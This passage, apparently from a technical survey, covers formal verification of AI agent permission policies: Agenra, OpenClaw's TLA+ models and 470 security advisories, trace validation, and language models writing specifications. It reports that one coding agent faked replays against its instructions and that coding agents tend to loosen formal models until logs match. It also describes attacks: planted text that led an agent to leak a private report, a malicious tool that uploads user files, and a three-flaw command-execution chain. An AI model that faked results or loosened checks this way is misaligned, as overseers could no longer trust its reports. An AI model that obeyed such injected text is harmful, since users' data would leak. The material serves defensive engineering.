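Neither implies the other. Small edits to the deletion policy produce all four combinations, if the forbidden sequences are those that delete the same object twice or delete anything else:

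| Change to the original policy | Safe? | Preserves every workflow? |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the two grants | Yes | Yes |
| Remove the grant for A | Yes | No |
| Add a second grant for A at the end | No | Yes |
| Widen the first grant to A or B | No | No |

An engineer can check safety with an ordinary invariant on the new policy. Preservation needs both policies, and sequences of calls can be long, so testing them one by one is not enough. Agenra, a policy language with its own enforcement software, uses a simulation instead. Imagine the two policies processing the same calls side by side, with a record of how much of each grant they have used. A simulation is a set of such paired records that meets two conditions:

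- It contains the starting pair, in which neither policy has used anything.
- Whenever the old policy allows a call from a pair in the set, the new policy allows it too, and the resulting pair is also in the set.

If such a set exists, the new policy allows every workflow that the old one allowed, whatever its length. When the change adds a second grant for A at the end, the set contains every pair in which both policies have made the same use of the first two grants and the new grant is unused. When the change widens the first grant, no such set exists, because after the agent deletes A, the old policy has used grant 2 and the new one has used grant 1, so only the old one allows B next.

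A simulation is an inductive invariant on pairs of states, one from each system, much like the comparison of two runs used for noninterference. If every grant has a finite limit, there are finitely many pairs, so TLC could also check them all.

Agenra doesn't need to search for a simulation for three common kinds of change: raising a grant's limit, adding grants at the end, and swapping neighboring grants that never apply to the same call. Raising a limit doesn't break old workflows because every grant always has at least as much left as under the old policy. The new policy may use an earlier grant than the old one did, but only where the old policy had exhausted that grant. For other changes, a program proposes a simulation and Lean checks it, so a certified result covers workflows of any length.

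Shivakumar and colleagues tested this on 51 changes, including all 24 orderings of a policy with four grants. A separate program explored every allowed sequence and found that 21 changes preserved all workflows and 30 did not. Agenra certified all 21 and none of the other 30. Sixteen of the 21 needed only the three simple kinds of change, and five needed a simulation. The researchers wrote the changes themselves, so the perfect score may not carry over to real maintenance. A failed certification also doesn't prove that a workflow is lost, because the method can reject a harmless change.

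One change came from Dyad, an open-source app builder, which raised its agent's free quota from five messages to ten. If each message can go to either of two chats, the old quota allows 63 sequences of messages, counting the empty one, and the new quota allows 2,047. Agenra certified that the new quota still allows all 63. But Dyad gives back quota when a message fails and resets it after a time, and Agenra's formal model includes neither rule, so the result covers only successful messages within one period.

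### Searching when there is no certificate

When Agenra can't certify a change, it searches call sequences up to a fixed length for forbidden ones and useful ones. If it finds neither, it reports the result as vacuous. In one example, an agent has to send the public part of a private report to Alice, once, with a reviewer's approval. Searches of up to four and five steps were both vacuous because a delivery takes six: read the report, extract the public part, look up Alice, extract the address, get approval and send. A tool that reported only the absence of violations would have called the policy safe after the five-step search, even though the agent can't send anything in five steps.

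At six steps, the search visited 66,575 states in less than a second and found a successful delivery and no violation. At eight steps, it visited 12.3 million states and took about two and a half minutes, so this method suits only short workflows. The same example shows again why preservation is not enough. Raising the limit on sends from one to two preserves every workflow, and Agenra certifies the change, but the search then finds a second approved send.

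In trials with live agents, Agenra blocked attacks no better than a guard hand-written by the researchers. When no guard was in place, planted text led a Qwen-based agent to send the private report in 15 of 20 runs. With either guard, the agent never sent it. The agent completed its task in only five of the 20 runs, with or without a guard. The main reason to use Agenra is therefore that it can check changes to a policy.

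### What the guarantee assumes

The proofs assume that each call finishes before the next begins. Agenra uses a lock to ensure this for calls that pass through it. The proofs also assume that outside services return the same results under the old and new policies.

Lean checks each call, but ordinary Python code translates the policy, passes the call to Lean and then runs the tool. Nobody has proved this code correct. If it runs the tool with arguments other than the ones Lean approved, the proofs don't cover what happens.

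Someone also has to declare correctly what each tool does. Agenra counts each call by its declared effects, so the declaration for a tool that deletes two files must include both deletions. When Shivakumar and colleagues registered a batch tool with fewer effects than it had, the enforcement point allowed a deletion that no grant covered.

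## The gap between the formal model and the running system

Any part of a formal model can differ from the running system, as the declaration of Agenra's batch tool did. The case for design checks therefore depends on its fifth premise, that the running system follows the checked design. OpenClaw is a good place to test that premise because its developers published TLA+ models of its permission rules and security researchers have reported hundreds of flaws in its code.

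OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer. It can read files, run commands and control a browser, and it takes instructions through messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram. A central program called the gateway authenticates connections and passes messages between the apps, the agent and the process that runs commands.

### OpenClaw's TLA+ models

The developers released their first formal models in January 2026. OpenClaw's *Formal verification (security models)* lists the claims they cover:

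| Area | Claim |
|---|---|
| Gateway exposure | If the gateway accepts connections from other machines, a token or password keeps out attackers who have neither |
| Command approval | A command runs only if it is declared and on the list of allowed commands, and a person approves it when the settings require that. Nobody can reuse an old approval |
| Pairing | Requests from new contacts expire, and the number waiting stays under a cap |
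| Message gating | In group chats where the agent responds only when mentioned, an unauthorized control command cannot get around that rule |
| Session isolation | Direct messages from different people stay in separate sessions unless someone links them or configures otherwise |

The project lists 18 checks that should pass and 17 that should fail. Each of the 17 runs on a "negative" version of a formal model, to which the developers have added a realistic bug. If a negative version passes, the property is too weak to detect the bug, as with the reversed rules that Hu and colleagues recommend.

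The cap on pairing requests is a good example. A minimal version of the rule needs only one action, which checks the cap and adds the request in a single step:

```
Request == /\ pending < MaxPending
           /\ pending' = pending + 1
```

In the negative version, these are two separate steps:

```
Begin(c) == /\ pending < MaxPending
            /\ passed' = passed \cup {c}
            /\ UNCHANGED pending

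Commit(c) == /\ c \in passed
             /\ pending' = pending + 1
             /\ passed' = passed \ {c}
```

Without a lock on the queue, two requests can both pass the size check before the program adds either of them, so a queue with a cap of one ends up with two. The model with the lock passes verification, which shows that the lock is enough to enforce the cap. Neither result shows whether OpenClaw's TypeScript code uses the lock.

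The project warns that the formal models and the code can drift apart, that results cover only the states TLC explores, and that some claims assume correct deployment and configuration. By October 2026, outsiders could not repeat the checks because the repository holding the formal models was not publicly reachable. The checks also did not run in the project's automated tests, so a programmer could invalidate a claim without any warning.

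In July 2026, OpenClaw's *Formal verification* claimed that the agent isolated direct-message sessions by default. The October version states that an owner's direct messages share one session by default, and recommends a stricter setting for inboxes with several users. The names of the relevant checks stayed the same, and without the repository, nobody outside the project can tell whether the formal model changed too. The October version also keeps the general claim about session isolation in the table above, which is hard to reconcile with the new default if several people write to the agent.

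### The 470 advisories

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts 470 security advisories by component. Researchers filed them between January 31 and April 15, 2026.

| Component | Advisories | A typical root cause |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 121 | It trusted addresses and requests that the agent supplied |
| Message channels | 119 | Rules identified senders by names that users can change |
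| Command policy | 77 | The program judged commands by their text |
| Tool dispatch | 69 | Checks on an input were missing or came too late |
| Container boundary | 39 | Settings reached the container software unchecked |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | Third-party instructions got the same trust as the owner's |
| Language model's context | 11 | Outside data could pass for instructions |
| Other | 6 | |

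The counts partly reflect where people looked. OpenClaw reports that it received 1,309 advisories between January 10 and April 30, published 535 of them and closed 746 as invalid. Many of the invalid ones described intended behavior, such as the agent running commands. The 470 are probably mostly published advisories, but a component with many reports may just have attracted more attention.

Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the flaws mainly to each component making its own trust decisions. In one case, three flaws together let an attacker run commands on the user's computer. One component let the agent specify which gateway to connect to, another sent login credentials to that address, and a third let anyone with those credentials rewrite the list of approved commands. The researchers rated none of the three critical on its own. They recommend a single policy boundary that receives every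 request along with its origin.

The message channels had a similar problem. Programmers wrote the connections to 15 messaging platforms separately, and 13 of the early advisories involved code that identified senders by a changeable name instead of a permanent account number. The code worked as its programmers intended. For at least one platform, a test checked that the agent accepted senders by username, and the developers had to reverse that test when they fixed the flaw.

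### Which flaws a design check could find

Nobody has published a test of OpenClaw's formal models against the advisories, so the following table is an inference from the root causes. It covers what a design-level formal model could show, not what OpenClaw's models showed.

| Root cause | Could a design check find it? |
|---|---|
| Components trust each other's requests without a common rule | Yes, if the formal model includes all the components involved |
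| Rules rely on names that users can change | Yes, if names and accounts are separate |
| A message from another agent counts as the user's | Yes, if each message has a label for its origin |
| Third-party skills get the owner's trust | Yes, if an attacker can publish a skill |
| Container settings go through unchecked | Partly. The engineer has to know which settings are dangerous |
| The program misreads what a command does | No, because the formal model has no command text |
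| A file path or network address leads somewhere unexpected | Usually no, for the same reason |

Design checks are good at finding flaws like the one in the gateway case, which is a sequence of steps that each component allows. To find it, the formal model must include the gateway, the agent and the list of approved commands together, and it must allow steps to change the list. Checking the gateway separately would miss the flaw, because the claim that a token keeps out attackers who lack one remains true even if another component gives the token away.

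Changeable names show how easily an engineer can simplify a flaw away. If the formal model has a single variable for the sender, then the name and the account are the same thing and nobody can impersonate anyone. The flaw appears only if the engineer separates them and lets people rename themselves:

```
Rename(u, n) == /\ name' = [name EXCEPT ![u] = n]
                /\ UNCHANGED accepted

Accept(u) == /\ name[u] \in Allowed
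             /\ accepted' = accepted \cup {u}
             /\ UNCHANGED name
```

TLC then finds a way for a stranger to be accepted in only two steps. If the platform requires names to be unique, it takes three steps, because the real owner has to give up the name first. None of OpenClaw's published claims covers this situation.

A design-level formal model of command policy treats a command as an object, such as `ListFiles`, which a rule either allows or blocks. OpenClaw's code instead receives a line of text and has to work out which program the shell will run and with which options. Suwansathit and colleagues found several unrelated ways it could get this wrong. Checking the model at a larger scope would not expose any of them, because the model does not include the text. Including it would require a description of how the shell interprets text, which would be too complex for a lightweight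 model.

### Generating parts of the formal model from the code

The simplest way to reduce drift is to generate the model's constants from the code. A script can read the allowed commands, default settings and tool names and write them into the TLA+ file before each check. If OpenClaw's default session setting changed between July and October, such a script would have passed the new value to TLC at the next check. The script could also read a particular user's configuration, which OpenClaw's claims currently assume to be correct.

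This keeps the data up to date but not the logic. If a programmer removes the lock on the pairing queue, every constant stays the same and the check still passes. Catching the change requires comparing what the two systems do.

### Checking logs against the formal model

Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications*, describe a method called trace validation. The program logs each important step, and TLC searches for a path through the formal model that matches the log line by line. In the earlier delegation example, an agent could send the private file only after reading it. The engineer would wrap the `Send` action like this:

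```
LoggedSend(x) == /\ log[line].event = "send"
                 /\ log[line].agent = x
                 /\ Send(x)
                 /\ line' = line + 1
```

If the log shows agent B sending the file without having read it, the model does not allow `Send("B")` at that point, and TLC cannot match the log beyond the previous line. No path through the model fits the whole log, so there is no counterexample to study. The engineer has to find the longest stretch TLC could match from the start of the log, then work out whether the code, the formal model or the logging is wrong.

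A log rarely records everything, so TLC tries possible values for whatever is missing. If *S* is the set of runs that the formal model allows and *T* is the set of runs that fit the log, the log passes when

*S* ∩ *T* ≠ ∅

A vague log makes *T* large, so *T* may include an allowed run even when the real run was forbidden. In the extreme case, a log that records only the number of steps matches any allowed run of that length. Vague logs also take longer to check. For one 90-step log, TLC explored 91 states when the log was complete and 557,000 when it contained only event names, even with a search method suited to the task.

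Cirstea and colleagues found mismatches in every system they tried. The method reliably catches one kind of bug in coordinators that wait for all participants to report that they are ready. If the coordinator counts the reports instead of recording who sent them, a participant who reports twice can make it proceed too early. An enforcement point that requires approval from two people would have the same bug if it only counted approvals.

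Published results with this method are mixed. *Conformance Checking at MongoDB* (Davis, 2025) describes a failed attempt from 2020. Two engineers spent ten weeks trying to match a database's logs to an existing TLA+ specification, and none of the logs matched. They needed a month just to record a consistent snapshot of the concurrent program. The specification also treated a change of leader as one step, but in the real database the old leader steps down before the new one takes over. Most of the work applied only to that specification, so the engineers would have had to start nearly from scratch on the next one.

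Microsoft's engineers had more success with the Confidential Consortium Framework, a system in which several computers keep a shared record. According to *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024), they improved the test setup and added the logging in about a day. Getting most of the logs to match the specification then took about two engineer-months, partly because they had to extend TLC. A second, simpler specification took about one engineer-week. The project, which also used ordinary model checking, found six serious bugs before they affected any users. A mismatch between the log and the specification exposed one bug that existing tests had already triggered but failed to detect because their pass conditions were too weak.

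An agent's enforcement point should be easier to log than a database. Davis recommends recording events that are easy to observe, such as network messages, and tool calls are also easy to observe. If every call passes through one enforcement point, the log also has a clear order. OpenClaw lacked this advantage, at least until April, because it made trust decisions in many places. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend a single policy boundary, which would make the system easier to check as well as safer.

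### Tests and replayed counterexamples

Trace validation covers only runs that have happened, and logs from ordinary use contain few attacks. Engineers can also generate tests from the formal model. One of Davis's colleagues did this for the rules that MongoDB's mobile database used to merge conflicting edits. Translating the rules into TLA+ took two weeks and exposed an infinite loop in the algorithm. The colleague then generated 4,913 tests from the model, which exercised every branch of the code, compared with 21% of branches for the handwritten tests and 92% for millions of automatically generated inputs.

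This should suit agent permissions well, because a test can send scripted calls to the enforcement point without involving a language model. The small calendar example had 243 sequences of five calls, so an engineer could run them all and compare each decision with the formal model's.

Counterexamples are also useful as tests, as AgentThread showed by replaying them on real software. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole process with AI coding agents, which read a program's code, write a TLA+ description, compare it with logs, run TLC and replay each counterexample on the real program. It found 249 bugs in 48 systems, and developers have so far confirmed 68 of the 89 reported to them. Checking a system cost a median of $57 and took a median of 3.69 hours. The systems were mainly databases, coordination protocols and concurrent software, not AI agents, so the results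 may not carry over fully to permission policies.

Replaying was essential because only 47.5% of the violations that reached this stage turned out to be real bugs. In nearly all the other cases, the coding agents found evidence in the program that the violation was not a bug and used it to correct the formal model or the property. The counterexamples for the bugs that TLC found had a median length of nine steps, and about a tenth had 18 or more.

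When a log does not match the formal model, a coding agent tends to loosen the model until it does, which human engineers rarely do. A formal model that permits every tool call at every moment would match any log but contain no information about the policy. Specula guards against this by also checking the loosened model against the required properties, which it will probably violate. With a weaker language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the coding agent also faked six replays by forcing the program directly into a faulty state, against its instructions, but it did not do this with Claude Opus 4.8. Anyone who relies on such a replay should confirm that it uses only steps an outsider could cause.

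### Running the rules that were checked

The gap is smaller if the system runs the same rules that the engineer checked, because it doesn't need a second copy that could become outdated. Agenra's enforcement point uses the Lean code that its proofs describe, and Amazon's gateway applies the same Cedar policies that its solver analyzes.

As in Agenra, other code still has to translate each real request into the terms the rules use. OpenClaw's 77 command-policy advisories show how much can go wrong in that translation.

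Engineers can reduce this risk by changing the system to fit the formal model. Suwansathit and colleagues suggest running approved commands without a shell, so that the system starts a named program with a fixed list of arguments. The formal model's simple command object would then represent what runs much more accurately. Similarly, one shared function that returns a permanent account number for every messaging platform would justify using a single variable for the sender in the model.

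In a security roadmap from May 2026, OpenClaw agrees that matching text is not enough to approve commands and describes how it now examines commands nested inside others. It also describes 148 code-scanning rules, each based on an advisory, report or review finding. These rules mainly catch mistakes similar to earlier ones, so they are unlikely to discover a new combination of permissions. But unlike OpenClaw's TLA+ checks, they inspect every proposed change to the code that users will run. The roadmap does not mention the TLA+ models.

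### Tools that change after the check

A formal model can also become wrong because someone else changes a tool. In an example from *ETDI* (2025), a user approves a wallpaper tool, and its provider later makes it search the user's documents for financial files and upload them, without changing the tool's name or version number. MCP clients typically do not recheck a tool's full definition on later calls. *MCP-38* (2026) adds that they do not alert users when a definition changes.

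Legitimate changes are common too. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that developers had modified 32.5% of MCP servers' original tools and deprecated 22.1% by the latest versions. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, measured slower change in the official MCP registry, where 11.9% of server records and 3.3% of server descriptions changed within 30 days. These registry figures can miss changes to tools, because the registry contains only a short description of each server, and a server can change its tools without changing that description.

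It is also hard to predict which servers will change. Bharti tested a policy of rechecking the 5% of servers that had changed most in the past. It caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, and no new servers. Bharti instead recommends storing a hash (a short fingerprint) of each server's description, rechecking a server whenever its hash changes, and occasionally checking the whole registry.

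An agent's host could do the same with full tool definitions. It would store their hashes with the result of the design check. If a tool's hash no longer matched, the host would block that tool until the check had run again. Many changes would be harmless. For example, if the formal model already lets the language model make any permitted call, new wording in a tool's description cannot lead to a sequence of calls that the check left out. However, a new tool can introduce such a sequence, as can a new argument that sends data to an outside address.

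A hash of the tool's definition does not reveal changes in what the tool does. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated identical calls to tools on 16 servers over 77 days. Seven tools began to give different results, although every server's recorded version stayed the same. In a separate test with tools that had turned malicious, verifying the tools' identity reduced corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%. But the wallpaper tool could pass a test of its results by supplying the same wallpapers while it uploaded the user's files.

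The formal model should therefore describe what a tool can do, not what its provider says it does. If the wallpaper tool has access to the user's documents and the internet, the engineer should treat it as able to read and send private files from the start. If it runs in a container without access to the documents, the result still holds however the provider changes the tool, as long as the container works. In OpenClaw, 39 of the 470 advisories concerned the container boundary.

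## Where the properties and labels come from

Even an agent that follows its checked design exactly can do the wrong thing, because a search program tests only the properties that someone has written down. Suppose a calendar agent has just moved Bob's meeting and has to email Bob about it. The designers are worried about leaks, so they allow emails only to people invited to the changed event, and only about public events:

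```
sig Person {}
sig Event { guests: set Person }
sig Public in Event {}

sig Email {
  to: one Person,
  changed, described: one Event
}

fact Policy {
  all m: Email | m.to in m.changed.guests and m.described in Public
}

assert OnlyPublicLeaves { all m: Email | m.described in Public }
assert RightNews { all m: Email | m.described = m.changed }

check OnlyPublicLeaves for 3
check RightNews for 3
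```

Here `changed` is the event the agent moved, and `described` is the event the email is about. Alloy finds no counterexample to `OnlyPublicLeaves`. It does find a counterexample to `RightNews`, with one person and two events, in which the agent moves Bob's meeting and then emails Bob the details of Friday's company lunch. Bob misses the meeting, even though the email goes to the right person and contains nothing secret. An engineer who wrote only `OnlyPublicLeaves` would not find this case.

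### Hazard analysis for agents

Doshi and colleagues derive properties with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method used in aviation and for autonomous vehicles. STPA looks for harm that arises when parts of a system interact, even if each part works correctly. Their version for agents has six steps:

1. List the stakeholders, including people who never use the agent but whom it affects.
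2. List what each of them values.
3. Turn each value into a possible loss.
4. Work out what the agent could do to cause that loss.
5. Decide which losses matter enough to prevent, and write a requirement for each.
6. Rewrite each requirement as a specification about data flows and tool calls, which a program can check.

For the calendar agent, this produces the two specifications that they checked in Alloy:

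| Step | The user | Other attendees |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Privacy | Timely communication |
| Loss | Private information gets out | News of a change arrives late |
| Unsafe behavior | The agent puts private information in an email | The agent changes an event without telling them |
| Requirement | Emails contain only essential event details, and nothing private unless the user authorizes it | The agent promptly notifies all other attendees of the change |
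| Specification | No email contains data that is private to its recipient | One email to every attendee directly follows each update |

(Doshi and colleagues do not spell out the unsafe behavior in the last column, but it follows from the loss.)

The last step can lose part of the requirement. The agent has to notify attendees "of the change", but the specification only counts emails. If Bob is also invited to the lunch, an email about the lunch satisfies both specifications. Someone could have caught this by adding "correct information" to the attendees' values, which leads to a property like `RightNews`. STPA gives people a chance to consider such a value, but it can't guarantee that they will.

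Doshi and colleagues demonstrate the method on this one agent and don't compare it with simpler ways of listing risks. They also restrict it to agents with a narrow task, because precise safety requirements are hard to state for general-purpose agents like OpenClaw.

### Labels that tools declare

A rule about private data also needs a label on the data. MCP's optional annotations do not reliably supply one, so Doshi and colleagues propose that every MCP server should have to declare three things:

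- what each tool can do, such as read, write or execute
- how secret its data is
- whether its output is verified or untrusted

A label can also have the value "unsure". The enforcement point could then block private data from reaching any tool that writes to an outside service, and ask the user when the label for personal information in an event title is "unsure".

The labels can be wrong because the tool's supplier writes them. A malicious supplier can hide an effect, as with the wallpaper tool, and an honest one can forget to declare it. Either way, a design check that relies on the label will pass. Doshi and colleagues expect companies to trust the labels on their own tools. For outside tools, they suggest using only trusted vendors or requiring someone to certify the labels first. They think it may eventually be possible to verify some labels against a tool's code.

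A label that is too strict does much less harm than one that is too loose. Labeling the company lunch private only makes the user answer an unnecessary question, but the agent may send a diagnosis to a colleague if the server labels it public. A host can therefore treat every unverified label as the strictest one, although users who get too many questions stop reading them.

A container can enforce some capability labels, but secrecy is harder because it depends on the recipient. A single "private" tag cannot express that Bob may read about his own meeting but not about the user's medical appointment, so the label would have to be a list of readers.

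### Translating a written policy into formal rules

Many companies already have written policies, so a language model could in principle translate them into formal rules. Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, tried this with the airline tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The airline's policy is 1,242 words long and governs an agent with 13 tools. They tried four methods:

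| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| A language model writes the rules in one attempt | Syntax errors, undefined symbols and incomplete rules |
| It also repairs the errors that Z3 reports | Valid syntax in 50 to 60 lines, but many essential rules missing |
| Amazon's automated reasoning tool writes them | About 600 lines and 95% coverage, as judged by a language model, but many rules too loose |
| The same tool, with custom instructions and manual corrections | The version they used |

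The loose rules are the most instructive failure. One part of the policy lets customers cancel within 24 hours of booking. The third method translated it roughly as the first line below and left out the second:

bookedWithin24Hours ⇒ mayCancel
mayCancel ⇒ bookedWithin24Hours

(The second line assumes there are no other grounds for cancelling.) While the agent runs, Z3 allows a call if some assignment of the remaining variables satisfies all the rules. For a week-old booking, the first line places no restriction on `mayCancel`, so Z3 can set it to true and the cancellation goes through. A person reading the English sentence understands that it forbids later cancellations, but the formula doesn't include this.

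In a design check, such a gap would tend to produce an absurd counterexample. At run time it just lets a call through.

The checker reduced the share of the agent's data-changing calls that were invalid from about half to 29%, but the agent also made fewer correct calls. The proportion of tasks completed rose slightly. The agent also became more consistent. Requiring success in all four attempts at a task, rather than in a single attempt, lowered the success rate by 26% with the checker and by 40% without it.

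These results may be optimistic, because Winston and colleagues found some of the loose rules by running the same benchmark and then fixed them. As in ActGov, a language model supplies some of the facts, such as when the customer booked, so Z3 may apply the right rule to the wrong date. The experiments used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which are now old, and newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes.

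### Extracting permissions from a task

In *FAVA*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) start from the user's task and the agent's instructions. They first examined instruction files for coding agents in public repositories. In 90% of the projects, the files contained rules about order, such as running tests before committing code, and over 40% had nested or conditional rules.

In FAVA, a language model turns the task into a structured record of what the user wants, which data needs protection, what the agent may do and where data may go. Ordinary code converts the record into a permission graph, in which labelled data flows from sources through tools to destinations. FAVA adds new events to the graph as the agent works. Before each action with outside effects, Z3 checks whether the graph contains a forbidden flow, such as a secret reaching the network. Like the airline checker, FAVA decides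 at run time and does not search the design for bad sequences in advance.

FAVA made the right decision in 90.5% of 801 test cases. This looks less impressive next to a guard that blocks everything, which the last column adds for comparison:

| Test set | Harmful cases blocked | Harmless cases allowed | FAVA's correct decisions | Correct if everything is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoBench | 196 of 201 | 1 of 16 | 90.8% | 92.6% |
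| OpenAgentSafety | 301 of 303 | 2 of 56 | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| ActPlane, public cases | 20 of 20 | 15 of 15 | 100% | 57.1% |
| ActPlane, recorded runs | 114 of 114 | 76 of 76 | 100% | 60.0% |

On the first two sets, where FAVA has to interpret ordinary task descriptions, it allowed only 3 of 72 harmless cases. It made no mistakes on the recorded runs, but there the benchmark supplied evidence of which steps were violations. The formal check therefore seems to work well when the labels are right, and most of the difficulty is in deriving them from plain language. With the labels removed, FAVA did no better than having no guard.

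Of FAVA's 76 errors, 69 were harmless cases it blocked and 7 were harmful cases it allowed. In one case, a user wanted an apology that quoted an offensive message, and FAVA classified the quotation as new abuse. In another, the language model missed a repository's testing rules, so Z3 had no testing rules to enforce. FAVA also misclassified some safe local operations as sending data out. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their formal guarantee applies only once the evidence is in the graph.

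An engineer could also check translated rules before deployment, much as ActGov checks the policies that a language model drafts. For the airline, the engineer could use Z3 to check whether the rules ever allow a week-old booking to be cancelled. But someone would first have to suspect that the rule was too loose.

### Language models as authors of formal models

A language model can also write the whole formal model, and syntax is no longer much of an obstacle. The SIGOPS article *Can LLMs Model Real-World Systems in TLA+*, by the team behind Specula, reports that most of the leading language models evaluated on 11 real systems scored close to 100% on syntax. *LLM2Alloy* (Rashid and Malik, 2026) reports that even GPT-4o produced valid Alloy code in every run without correction.

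Describing the actual system is harder. In the SIGOPS evaluation, formal models written by the leading language models averaged about 46% for matching logs of the real software and 41% for satisfying the required invariants. The team had already noticed the cause when they asked Claude to describe Etcd, a database that uses a protocol called Raft. Claude's answer closely resembled the TLA+ in the original Raft paper and had little to do with Etcd's code.

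Another example comes from ZooKeeper, a coordination service whose servers vote for a leader. When a server changes its vote, the real software replaces the old vote with the new one. Claude Sonnet's version kept both, as textbook examples often do, so it could count votes that servers had already changed.

The same tendency could hide a flaw in an agent's permissions. A language model trained on the MCP documentation might describe a host that asks for consent before every tool call, even if the real host has an "always allow" button.

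Access to the running code helps a great deal. Cheng and colleagues compared Specula with Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, on five systems, using the same language model for both. Claude Code's formal models scored 70% on agreement with the software's logs, and Specula's scored 100%. Specula found 62 bugs and Claude Code found two. Specula did better because it repeatedly compared its formal models with the software and corrected them. Giving Claude Code the official TLA+ tools raised its total only to three bugs, so a lack of TLA+ knowledge was not its main problem.

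### Properties worth checking

A formal model can be valid and accurate and still come with useless properties. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) had three language models write TLA+ from descriptions of 100 systems. Of the 300 results, 30 passed TLC with the benchmark's settings. Many of the others failed only because they used different names from the ones the settings expected. Of the 30 that passed, nine described systems that never left their initial state, and another nine checked only that variables held the right type of data. Only the other 12 tested any real behavior. The strongest of the three language models was Claude Opus 4.5, so current ones may do better.

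Wayne, who teaches TLA+ professionally, draws a similar conclusion from experience in Computer Things' *AI is a gamechanger for TLA+ users* (2025). Wayne found that Claude was good at fixing syntax and at turning a precise English description into a formal property, but the properties it came up with by itself were mostly trivial. When TLC found a bug caused by two processes acting at once, Claude often suggested either permitting the bug or assuming it could not happen.

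By March 2026, 4% of the TLA+ files on GitHub contained the word "Claude", and Wayne had seen specifications that beginners produced with it. *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, published in Computer Things, examines an Alloy specification of a rule for importing data. The rule accepts an import if it is signed or if the policy allows unsigned imports. One assertion is that the rule rejects an import when neither condition holds, which follows directly from the definition. The file also did not compile, so evidently nobody had run it.

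`OnlyPublicLeaves` in the calendar example has the same weakness, because it repeats half of the fact `Policy`. Reversing a rule to see whether any check fails, as the NIST guidance recommends, would not expose the problem, because the assertion does fail without that half of `Policy` and so looks useful. A more useful property describes an outcome that several rules or steps must produce together, such as each attendee learning the correct new time.

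A property can also come from the wrong source. Rashid and Malik had GPT-4o describe Flipper, a library for switching software features on and off, once from its documentation and once from its code. According to the documentation, every feature has a unique name. GPT-4o turned this into a condition to check, and tests based on it showed that the library accepts duplicate names. In the version based on the code, GPT-4o made unique names an Alloy fact, so the tests were built on that assumption and missed the bug. The 37 tests that GPT-4o wrote directly from the documentation, without Alloy, also missed it.

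This evidence comes from one bug in one library, and the researchers used Alloy only as a step towards writing tests, not to search for counterexamples. Still, it suggests deriving the properties to check from what the agent's users were promised, and the rules from the actual configuration. If both come from the configuration, they will probably share its mistakes.

Specula shows that language models can find useful properties when there is enough evidence. It has to cite a source for each invariant, usually code, comments or bug reports. Even so, it had to revise invariants for 36 of its 48 systems. For example, MongoDB can report data as committed before writing it to disk. The developers chose this to save time, but the standard Raft invariant would treat it as a bug. A new agent has no history of bug reports and fixes, and its code won't show whether the user minds Bob knowing about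 a medical appointment.

### Whether people understand the examples

Someone also has to interpret what the search finds. Danas, Nelson and colleagues tested this in *User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output* with about 60 students in a course that taught Alloy. The students had described a system for freeing unused computer memory. The system failed whenever pieces of memory referred to each other in a circle, and the students had to write a rule that excluded circles of any length.

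One group saw only minimal counterexamples, which contain nothing unnecessary. The other saw only maximal ones, which contain as much as the scope allows. Many students found these so frustrating that they switched back to ordinary Alloy:

| Counterexamples | Students | Stayed with them | Excluded all circles | Excluded only pieces that refer to themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 35 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
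| Maximal | 25 | 15 | 2 | 5 |

The numbers are too small to show which kind is better, and no separate group used ordinary Alloy. But the mistake in the last column is easy to make with permissions too. The earlier delegation rule, for example, covered pairs of agents but not groups of three.

When Alloy finds no counterexample, it can highlight a set of constraints that is enough to rule one out. Danas and colleagues mention that an unexpectedly small set can reveal a problem with the property. For `OnlyPublicLeaves`, the second half of `Policy` would be enough, which shows that the assertion merely repeats it.

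Other ways of presenting results have had mixed success. Dyer, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Applying Cognitive Principles*, found that it sometimes helps to show people cases that break the rules alongside cases that obey them. For an agent, this could mean showing an email the policy blocks next to one it allows. The benefit of showing several cases at once was less clear.

In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023), all 13 participants at Bosch, an engineering company, agreed at least somewhat that a counterexample explained in plain language could save time. Those answers are opinions and don't show how well the participants understood the counterexamples. Language models can now write such explanations, and Wayne found in 2025 that Claude accurately summarized counterexamples of more than 20 steps.

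### Choosing between candidate rules

People may find it easier to judge a concrete case than a formula. Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Synthesizing Test Cases for Narrowing Specification Candidates*, use this to choose between several formal versions of the same requirement, whether experts or language models wrote them. Their program looks for a case that some candidates allow and others forbid. For candidates φ₁ to φₙ, it gives a SAT solver this formula:

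(φ₁ ∨ … ∨ φₙ) ∧ ¬(φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ)

Each solution splits the candidates into two groups, and the program repeats the search within each group until it can tell all the candidates apart. A person then marks every case as acceptable or not.

In their example, only researchers may enter a secure lab, but a faulty rule lets other employees have keys to it. Four possible repairs all keep employees out:

1. Employees must have a key to another room, but none to the lab.
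2. Employees may have any keys except lab keys, or none at all.
3. Employees may not have any keys.
4. Employees must have a key to another room, and all researchers, but nobody else, have lab keys.

Two cases are enough to choose between them:

| Is an employee without keys acceptable? | Is it acceptable if an employee has an ordinary key and a researcher has no lab key? | Chosen repair |
|---|---|---|
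| No | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Yes | No | 3 |
| No | No | 4 |

Checking the security property alone could not settle this, because all four repairs satisfy it. They differ in what else they permit.

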